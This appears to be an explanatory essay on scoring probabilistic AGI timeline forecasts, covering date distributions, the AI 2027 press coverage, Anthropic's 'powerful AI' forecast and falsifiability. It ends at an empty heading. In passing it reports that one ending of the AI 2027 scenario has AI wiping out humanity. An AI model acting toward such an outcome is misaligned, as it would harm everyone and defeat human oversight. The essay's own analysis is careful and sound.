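# Whether probabilistic forecasts of technology timelines can be judged by track record

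## What a forecast of a date says

A technology forecast is a prediction of when a technology will arrive or how far it will have advanced by some date. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, many of the most disputed forecasts have been about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. A forecaster's track record, meaning their earlier forecasts compared with what happened, is the obvious thing to ask for before believing their next forecast.

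How easy it is to draw up that list depends on the form of the forecasts. Many early ones named a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. AGI did not arrive in 2010, so Moravec's first forecast was wrong if read as a **firm prediction**, a statement that something will or will not happen by a date, with no probability attached. Readers can check a firm prediction once the date has passed, provided they agree on what the event means. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats the AI company's forecast in a similar way. It counts the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems plainly cannot automate any of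 several kinds of work, including AI research.

A **probability forecast** assigns numerical probabilities to outcomes, such as "a 40% chance by 2030". Many people who forecast AI now go further and give a **date distribution**, which divides 100% of the probability among all the dates when the event might happen and the possibility that it never does.

### Reading a date distribution

The easiest way to read a forecast of a date is to add up the probability year by year. The running total is called the cumulative curve, and its height at any date is the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve cannot fall, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. For example, it levels off at 70% if the forecaster gives "never" a probability of 30%.

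The curve yields three summaries. The **median date** is where it crosses 50%, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by then. The **modal date** is the year or period with the most probability, which is where a year-by-year curve climbs fastest. The **80% interval** runs from the date where the curve crosses 10% to the date where it crosses 90%, so the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that the event falls outside it. If the forecaster puts more than 10% on "never", the interval has no upper end, and if they put more than 50% there, the forecast has no median date.

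These summaries can differ widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modal year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, so it is correct to report both that he thought 2028 the most likely year and that he thought such AI would probably not exist by 2028. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

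The mode comes before the median here because the distribution has a long tail of late dates, since an event can be decades late but there is a limit to how early it can come. In the December 2025 update from AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, gave a median of mid-2032 for the full automation of coding. His 10th percentile was five years before the median, and his 90th percentile, in 2085, was more than fifty years after it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* gave an everyday example. Someone who plans a project step by step may estimate four months and still expect it to take six, because each delay is unlikely but there is a good chance of at least one.

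Readers also can't work out a forecaster's view of the time between two events by subtracting one published median date from the other, because medians of long-tailed quantities do not add up. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Lifland noted that his median for expert-level AI fell three years after his median for automated coding, but his median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years.

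### Three invented forecasters

In a hypothetical example, three forecasters agree on the definition of a technological milestone. On 1 January 2025, each gives a probability distribution for the date it will be reached.

| Forecaster | 2025–27 | 2028–30 | 2031–35 | 2036–50 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Wide | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Late | 5% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 30% |

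Adding the probabilities from left to right gives the cumulative curves. To turn these into dates, we have to assume how probability is spread within each range, and the simplest assumption is that it is spread evenly. The narrow forecaster, for instance, puts 60% on the first three years, and so reaches 50% after five-sixths of that time, or two and a half years.

| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 | Median date | Modal range | 80% interval |
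|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% | 85% | 95% | 99% | mid-2027 | 2025–27 | mid-2025 to mid-2033 |
| Wide | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | mid-2033 | none (all equal) | mid-2026 to after 2050, or never |
| Late | 5% | 15% | 30% | 70% | mid-2043 | 2036–50 | mid-2029 to after 2050, or never |

The narrow forecaster comes closest to a firm prediction but still assigns a 40% probability to the years after 2027. The wide forecaster's median date is mid-2033, but that forecast makes 2033 no more likely than 2032 or 2034, and less likely than any year before 2031.

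The late forecaster's mode depends on whether we compare ranges or single years, because the ranges in the table differ in length. The range 2036–50 has the most probability, but spread over fifteen years it comes to about 2.7% a year. The 10% on 2028–30 comes to about 3.3% a year, which makes 2028, 2029 and 2030 the most likely single years. A news report could therefore truthfully say that this forecaster considers 2029 as likely as any other year, even though their median is 2043. Below, the mode of each of the three forecasters means the range in the table with the most probability.

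### Forecasts of magnitudes

Forecasts of quantities have the same form as forecasts of dates. A forecaster who is asked for a company's revenue next year, or for the best score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), can spread probability over the possible figures, and the result has a cumulative curve, a median, a mode and an 80% interval. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gave many such ranges. One was for the "time horizon" that AI would need before it could outdo the best human programmers. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Each bound differs from the median by a factor of 120, so the interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

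A forecast of a date and a forecast of a value can also express the same belief. Because a record score can only rise, the chance that the record reaches 90% by the end of 2027 equals the chance that it stands at 90% or more on the last day of 2027. A forecast of next year's revenue can be checked next year, whatever the figure turns out to be, whereas a forecast of a date can stay open for as long as the event has not happened.

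### How a distribution turned into a date

Few readers ever see the curve. They see a year, and an episode from January 2026 shows what can happen then.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate programming in early 2027, take over the work of improving AI, and produce superintelligence by the end of that year. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030. At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, and several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its forecast.

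The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a republished Guardian report, said that Kokotajlo had rolled back his "timeline for AI doom". His forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and his new horizon for superintelligence was 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the same dates and described a delay of about three years. Both articles mentioned that 2027 had been the "most likely" year and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) conveyed none of this uncertainty. It opened with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, although nobody dies on that date in the scenario.

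AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded the same month. It said the forecasters had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. The newspapers had compared an old modal year with a different kind of figure. In most cases, this was the new model's output with every input set to its median value, though the Washington Post also used Kokotajlo's new median date. Several newspapers had also presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's inputs.

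The documents of April 2025 bear the authors out on the main point. For the arrival of a "superhuman coder", Lifland and Jurkovic printed these forecasts, all on the assumption that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply failure got in the way:

| Forecaster | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Forecasters at the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

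Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch drew attention to the disagreement in a separate post, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. Co-author Scott Alexander announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, adding the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 during the writing, but 2027 was still his mode, and changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster.

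The newspapers had some basis for their reports too. The scenario had a year in its title, and its opening lines called it the authors' "best guess", while the medians were in a supplement and a blog post. AI Futures Project acknowledged this in its reply, calling the comparison wrong "but tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". The website did label its default output as Lifland's, though the authors have since switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs. AI Futures Project's own December update also reported a delay of roughly three to five years in the median for full coding automation, from 2027 to 2028 in the old model to 2032 in the new one. "About three years" was a fair description of the change in the model but a poor one of the change in the authors' beliefs, since in 2025 Lifland had already placed his own median later than the model's.

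Comparing mode with mode and median with median gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI moved from 2027 to about 2028, and his median from 2028 to the end of 2030. Comparing the old mode with the new median gives a change of more than three years, and comparing it with a 2034 date for superintelligence gives seven. All of these comparisons correctly show the forecast moving later. The authors also revised their dates before and after this episode. Under the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the authors reported that they had written to each publication about the error, and that the only one to respond denied making any.

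*AI 2027* bases its scenario on the most likely year (the mode), which a reader in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* found "a bit disingenuous" when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. A co-author replied that the mode is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writer is open about it. He added that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when drafting began. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but it does little to justify putting the year in the title. Lifland told AXRP that the name had contributed to readers fixating on the date, more than the team had anticipated. Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks most people treat any named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened, and he expects some of these complaints when 2027 arrives.

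The same complaint applies to the narrow forecaster. If 2027 ends without the milestone, anyone who remembers only "2025–27" will call the forecast a failure, and the forecaster will point to the 40% on later dates. The wide forecaster had 80% on those dates and the late forecaster 95%. If the milestone instead arrives in 2026, the late forecaster had allowed for that too, with 5% on the three years together. None of the three gave any range in the table a probability of zero, so each can say that whatever happens was in the forecast. This leaves open what later events can show about each of them.

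## Forecasts too vague to score

Later events can count for or against the three invented forecasters only because each gave numbers and all three agreed on what the milestone was. Many real forecasters give no numbers, have no agreed milestone, or both. They are **hedging**, which means spreading probability widely or wording a forecast loosely so that few outcomes count heavily against it.

A forecast that gives 20% to each of five date ranges is cautious, but it can be scored once the milestone arrives. A verbal probability such as "could", "we expect" or "on track" can't be scored until someone assigns it a number. If the outcome itself is loosely defined, even exact probabilities can't be scored until someone sets **resolution criteria**, the rules for what counts as the event having happened. Ideally the forecaster does this in advance.

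A loose definition can make forecasts harder to score than a vague probability does. Suppose the three forecasters had never agreed on a definition, and the milestone arrives in 2026 on a generous reading but only in 2033 on a demanding one. On the generous reading, the narrow forecaster did best, with 60% on the right range, compared with 20% for the wide forecaster and 5% for the late one. On the demanding reading, the narrow forecaster did worst, with 10%, compared with 20% for the wide forecaster and 15% for the late one. Whoever chooses the definition afterwards therefore decides which forecaster did best.

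A forecast of AI "timelines" may be too vague to score if it doesn't say which event it predicts. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* lists six different events that people mean by the word, ranging from the development of an AI with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth.

### The numbers behind the words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for the estimate, later told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20, so they had agreed on the wording without agreeing on whether an attack was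 likely. Kent described the episode in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

Andrew and Michael Mauboussin published a much larger test in Harvard Business Review in 2018. They asked about 1,700 people to put percentages on common expressions. Most people put "always" at or near 100%, but most answers for "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to about 80%. A forecaster who calls an event a real possibility can therefore claim to have meant 80% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, and many readers will have understood the phrase each way.

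Sometimes the rest of a text helps to show what probability a forecaster meant. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried this in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). The book, published in 1967 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations for the rest of the century. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would happen, or only that 90 to 95 of them had a great likelihood of happening. Muehlhauser suggests that "a great likelihood" could mean anything from 65% to 90%.

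Muehlhauser settled on the first reading because of a second list in the same book. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which the book describes as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so if everything on the main list was more likely than everything on this one, each item on the main list must have had a probability above 83%. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that two futurists who wrote loosely kept the probabilities on their two lists from overlapping.

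Kahn and Wiener did badly on either reading, and the choice affects only how badly. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts rate the 100 forecasts, and they judged about 45 accurate. On the milder reading, using its lowest figures, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 58 successes (65% of 90). On the other reading, they expected twice as many as they got.

The figure of 45 also depends on how Albright handled disagreement. His experts used a five-point scale on which 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, and 3 one that had not come true yet. A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. A forecast rated 1 by four experts and 3 by the other four would have passed, although half the panel thought it had not come true. The experts agreed most on plainly worded items such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least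 on items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

### Looking for a long-range track record

For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser searched for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He thought it was difficult to learn much of value from these studies, and he gave seven reasons.

Some forecasts are worded too loosely to score. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew from a few users to billions, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

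Muehlhauser contrasted vague forecasts with ones precise enough to judge, such as a 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370. The forecast was strictly wrong, but it missed by less than 3%, and most people would call it good. Even a precise forecast needs a stated margin of error, such as an 80% interval, before two judges will reliably agree on whether it was right.

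Precise wording also doesn't help if the data needed to score a forecast are missing. In 1967, a forecaster expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

The next two obstacles make a score hard to interpret. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed 50% or 90%. There was also usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with. A forecaster can build an excellent record by predicting only easy things, and we can detect this by checking how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts, each question came with a fixed set of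 answers, so he knew that random guessing would be right half or a third of the time. A forecast that some invention will exist by 2000 has no such set of alternatives.

The remaining obstacles come from how people ran the exercises. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since even the people running the most prominent projects seem never to have checked their results. Few studies were designed to show why some forecasts did better than others. Muehlhauser also doubted how much any of these studies applied to the forecasts his own organisation made when it awarded grants.

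Fye and colleagues (2013) nevertheless tried to score old technology forecasts. They gathered forecasts from published documents, worked out whether and when each predicted event had happened, and tested whether nine attributes of the forecasts were linked to accuracy. Only two were linked to it, the forecasting method and the time horizon. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than the rest, and so were shorter-range forecasts. Expert judgement had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods predicted timing more accurately.

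Muehlhauser thought the study unusually open about its methods, and he commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from Carie Mullins, who had co-written it. Mullins registered her plan in advance and finished in 2018. According to the notes to the review on Open Philanthropy's site, she treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in roughly a given year. This gave her a way to define "approximately correct", but it also led to verdicts that Muehlhauser found counterintuitive. The carbon dioxide forecast shows how this method could produce such a verdict. It was less than 3% off as a forecast of a quantity, but about five years early as a forecast of a date, because the concentration reached 380 around 2005. A 1987 forecast that 52% of German women of working age would have registered jobs in 1990 hardly makes sense as a forecast of a date.

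Both studies compared their forecasters with "null models", estimates of how well random forecasts would have done. Muehlhauser wrote that he did not find these convincing but gave no reasons. Part of the problem is probably that the forecasters had no fixed set of alternatives to choose from, so the estimate depends on which other forecasts a random forecaster could have made. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusion from the 2018 study, though he thought someone could score its forecasts again by other methods.

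### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

A recent forecast by the AI company Anthropic combines a verbal probability with a loosely defined outcome. In March 2025 the company sent the White House its recommendations for American AI policy. On its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined powerful AI by four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
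- the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work has, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
- the ability to reason autonomously through complex tasks over hours, days or even weeks
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

The recommendations themselves were more cautious about the date. Anthropic (2025) wrote there that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

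Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of the forecast in November 2025, set out to make it checkable. He did so by asking what AI with these abilities would be able to automate, and arrived at three conditions:

- AI could do all or virtually all AI research and development, and without human help would advance the field at least as fast as human researchers do.
- In most scientific fields, AI could take over virtually all the research that people at a given company or laboratory can do remotely.
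- AI could do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

He takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but generously allows until July 2027 for at least one of the conditions to be met. He thought the condition on AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the AI companies.

Greenblatt also had to infer the probability. He thought "we expect" suggested more than 50%, and "could" perhaps 25% or more. He read the sentence about the current administration as implying roughly 80% by January 2029, which is compatible with either figure for 2027. He provisionally assumed that Anthropic meant around 50%, and invited corrections. This is a sensible compromise, but because the number is his own inference, Anthropic could disown it whatever happens. Greenblatt's own probability was about 6%, mainly because existing trends in the length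 of tasks that AI could complete pointed to a later date. He also noted that a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% forecasts often fail, so one failure would not prove much.

### What both have said since

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could emerge within one to two years, according to Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*. In February he gave probabilities. IANS's *AI may reshape global power before 2030* reported that he was 90% confident powerful AI would exist within ten years and saw a "50-50" chance of its emerging in one to three years. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate AI's abilities to computing power, held for "only a year or two longer".

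None of these statements withdraws the March 2025 forecast, but they give later dates. A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028, and the 50-50 chance could apply to any date up to early 2029. The June statement is also conditional on the scaling laws holding, so if powerful AI fails to arrive, Amodei could say that they had not held. So far, a commenter under the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post looks right to have guessed that the 2027 date was a "slightly stale" company line rather than a strongly held view, and that Anthropic would either update it or quietly drop it.

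Greenblatt has moved the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He admitted he had underestimated how well AI could do large software tasks whose results are easy to check. The post gave no new figure for early 2027.

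A footnote to that post shows how much such a forecast depends on the definition. Greenblatt gave 30% to "parity", the point at which a company would lose less by firing all its human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. He gave about 26% to full automation, meaning that firing the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. Readers could easily take either milestone for "AI that does AI research".

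### Which parts have come true

By December 2026 the answer for Anthropic's four properties depends on how demanding the reader is.

| Property | Lenient reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines | AI matches leading scientists on some problems in several fields | AI matches them on most of their work in more than half of all fields |
| Use of all digital interfaces | AI can operate them | AI operates them as reliably as a skilled employee |
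| Autonomous work over days or weeks | AI completes some tasks of that length | AI completes most tasks of that length that an employer would assign |
| Control of physical equipment | AI can run some instruments and robots | AI can run whatever a laboratory or factory has |

Models could already operate a mouse, a keyboard and a browser when Anthropic made the forecast, so on the lenient reading part of it was already true. On that reading, the last property requires little more than a robot that accepts digital commands.

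The evidence on long tasks is mixed. In his spring post, Greenblatt described giving AI agents two very large software projects. After an hour or two of instructions and some reminders to keep going, they completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work on them. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier. Both can be right, since Greenblatt's projects were the kind where AI can check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt also pointed out that Amodei's original description didn't make clear whether the AI must work for days or do work that would take a person days. The two differ because a fast AI might finish a person's week of work in an hour.

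Greenblatt's condition on AI research can be checked against a much better source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluation group spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's findings that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Human researchers still controlled the process, and AI worked largely as their assistant. Anthropic had therefore not met the condition by October 2026, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

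Whether October's evidence passes depends on the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the line its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had not reached the separate threshold of full automation. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* had warned in February that AI research was unlikely to be automated in one recognisable event, and that in some sense its automation was already under way.

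"Acceleration" is ambiguous too. Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to estimate what Anthropic should expect along the way, and one of his milestones was that AI would make research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026. His own forecast was about 1.75 times by the end of the year. In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which would easily pass the milestone. The 1.9-fold pace of improvement measures AI progress rather than engineers' speed, and Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. On that estimate, a 1.9-fold pace is compatible with engineers working five times as fast, and Anthropic may well have met the milestone. Neither figure measures acceleration as he defined it, which was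 the value to the company of having all its engineers work faster.

### Any of them or all of them

A forecast with several parts also needs a rule for combining them. Under Greenblatt's rule, the forecast is false if AI meets none of his three conditions. It is presumably true if AI meets all three, since he describes powerful AI as capable of all of them. The rule doesn't settle the case where AI can automate AI research by July 2027 but not most office work. Anthropic could then fairly say that the most important part had come true, though a critic could fairly object that there was still no "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the company's own summary of what it expected.

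The choice of rule can matter more than the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives the three conditions probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that AI meets at least one is 76%, and the chance that it meets all three is 4%. If AI can only meet them in order, from easiest to hardest, those chances are 50% and 20%. The same person could truthfully report anything from 4% to 76% for "powerful AI" without changing their mind about any condition. Differing definitions may also explain some of the gap between Greenblatt's 6% and the 50% he ascribed to Anthropic, because he gave the 6% for his own version of powerful AI and the company never said whether it accepted that version.

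### Strict criteria and named judges

Stricter criteria make forecasts easier to score but can miss what the forecaster meant. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This is much easier to check than "powerful AI", and Greenblatt believed it had not come true on time. He also thought it was a poor measure. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's programmers committed in autumn 2025, yet staff reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. AI could have reached 90% on schedule without the change in productivity that made the prediction interesting, or brought about that change while writing a smaller share of the code.

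Careful forecasters can also leave a milestone's definition unclear. Greenblatt worried that AI Futures Project's definition of AI that outdoes top experts was weaker than intended, because it might not require AI to beat the best people in every important field of research. He added that requirement when he gave his own probabilities for the milestone, so his dates and theirs are for slightly different events. Any forecast is hard to score when what happens fits the wording of the definition but not its purpose, or the purpose but not the wording.

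Another remedy is to leave the wording loose and name a judge in advance, as Muehlhauser describes in the notes on Open Philanthropy's site. The forecaster writes down the imprecise forecast, perhaps with examples of what would satisfy it, and names a person or panel who will later decide whether it came true. The forecaster then makes a second, precise forecast by giving a probability that the judge will say yes.

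The forecasting site Metaculus used named judges to settle a question about low-energy nuclear reactions, a disputed source of energy. The question was whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its device gave off substantial excess heat. No definition of convincing evidence would have satisfied both believers and sceptics, so Metaculus left the decision to Huw Price and Carl Shulman, who had a bet on the matter. If they disagreed, three named physicists would decide by majority vote.

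Muehlhauser warns that appointing judges in advance can be prohibitively expensive. It also changes what the forecaster is predicting, because the probability now has to account for how the judges will think and the chance that they will be unwilling or unable to decide. Still, a judge chosen beforehand is better than one chosen by whichever side is unhappy with the result, and for a forecast like Anthropic's it may be the only practical choice.

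Such a judge would need access to the company. METR had it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a reply quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If AI automates AI research by July 2027, the first people able to confirm it will either work for the company that made the forecast or have seen its data on terms that keep them from publishing much of it.

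## Whether a probability can be refuted

Suppose a forecaster gives exact numbers and everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as the event. A sceptic can still argue that nobody can test the forecast:

1. A claim is testable only if some possible observation would contradict it.
2. A date distribution that gives some probability to every date, and to "never", contradicts no observation.
3. So such a distribution is untestable.

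The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that these distributions contradict no possible outcome is hard to deny, because all three invented forecasters gave every range some probability. The sceptic's point holds for any forecaster, however confident, who gives no range a probability of zero.

The premise about testability is weaker, because it would make "this coin is fair" untestable, along with every forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Scientists and weather forecasters test such claims all the time, so they must be using some looser standard.

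*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) uses a simple model to show why keeping the strict standard and requiring forecasters to rule something out would backfire. A tester wants to know which colours of ball are in an urn. She pays an expert only if he declares at least one colour impossible, and she fines him if someone then draws that colour. An expert who has never looked in the urn can pick the "impossible" colour at random. With five possible colours, his chance of a fine is one in five whatever the urn contains, so he can expect to at least break even if the payment is at least a fifth of the fine. An expert who has looked and seen all five colours has to misreport what he knows to get paid.

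The same would happen with five date ranges. An ignorant forecaster who ruled one out at random would usually pass, and an honest forecaster would have to feign certainty. Olszewski and Sandroni prove a similar result for experts whom the tester can check against unlimited data. They also show that a different contract, which penalizes experts for results that fall short of a contradiction, can separate informed experts from ignorant ones. This raises the question of what evidence short of a contradiction should count against a forecast.

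### Treating the very improbable as ruled out

The sceptic's standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. But in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), Popper conceded that probability statements "will not be falsifiable". If a coin lands heads every time we toss it, we will stop believing it is fair, but no finite run of heads contradicts the claim that it is fair. A fair coin can produce a run of any finite length, and we should expect it to if we toss it enough times.

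He saw this as a threat to his whole account of science, since physicists plainly use and abandon probability hypotheses. He answered that they adopt a rule of treating extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis prohibited them, and that they regard the hypothesis as "practically falsified" when such results occur.

To show why science needs the rule, Popper imagined someone explaining gravity as a coincidence. If particles move at random and the universe lasts long enough, there will almost certainly be a period in which everything happens to move as the law of gravity requires, and we might be living in it. No observation contradicts this story, and a similar one could be told about any regularity, so Popper thought it worthless. A forecaster who responds to every surprise with "I never said it was impossible" protects the forecast from refutation in the same way.

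However, the rule does not fit a single forecast very well, because Popper meant it for effects that scientists can reproduce. He allowed that the molecules in a small volume of gas might for a moment all gather in one part of it. A physicist who saw this could not reproduce it, and so could never tell whether it was a real fluctuation or an observational error. The first arrival of a technology cannot be repeated either. The rule applies more naturally to a forecaster's whole record, because if events they call very unlikely keep happening, we can stop blaming bad luck.

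### Naming the event in advance

An older principle does cover single events. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot argued that we can learn about the world from probability theory only by treating events of vanishingly small probability as impossible. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) traces the history of this idea, later called Cournot's principle. In its strong form, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a given trial, while in its weak form such events happen only rarely over many trials. Under the strong form, we can test a forecast by naming in advance an event to which the forecaster gave a tiny probability, and rejecting the forecast if it happens.

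The words "in advance" are essential, because something very improbable happens whatever the outcome. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer 2024) gives the example of a lottery that draws five numbers out of 90, in which one of about 44 million possible combinations has to come up.

Dates work the same way. The wide forecaster spread 20% over the 1,095 days of 2025–27, or about 1 in 5,500 for each day. The narrow forecaster gave each day about 1 in 1,800. If the milestone arrives on 9 June 2026, the narrow forecaster will have been right about the range, yet a critic could object that both forecasters had thought that date almost impossible. A critic who chooses the event after it happens can refute any forecaster this way.

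*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) points out that critics also have to limit how many events they name. If they name twenty independent events with a probability of 5% each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen even if every probability is correct.

The principle also doesn't settle how small a probability has to be to count as a refutation. According to Shafer and Vovk, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel set it at one in a million for matters on a human scale. Borel's threshold would shield almost any technology forecast from refutation. To refute the wide forecaster with it, a critic would have to specify the milestone's arrival time in 2025–27 to within about eight minutes.

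A threshold of 5% is more practical. The narrow forecaster fails this test if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2035, and the late forecaster fails if it arrives by the end of 2027. The wide forecaster gave at least 20% to every range in the table, so they cannot fail on any of those ranges. They could still fail if a critic chose a shorter period, such as the first half of 2026, which has a probability of 3.3%. But a critic would pick those six months only if they had a reason to think the milestone would arrive then, in which case they would be offering a rival forecast.

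Many philosophers reject Cournot's principle. Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy" in a passage that Shafer quotes. The principle is false as a statement about the world, because improbable events happen. It is easier to defend as a rule for rejecting forecasts, since we know roughly how often it will reject correct ones. With a threshold of 5%, a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will fail no more than about one test in twenty.

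Shafer suggests replacing certainty with prediction. Every probability is then a forecast, and forecasters choose a few simple, high-probability ones in advance as predictions. The narrow forecaster could predict that the technology will arrive by the end of 2035, and the late forecaster that it won't arrive before 2028, each at 95%. This is a good habit, but it doesn't help with the wide forecaster, whose table has no probability above 80%.

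### Comparing forecasts with one another

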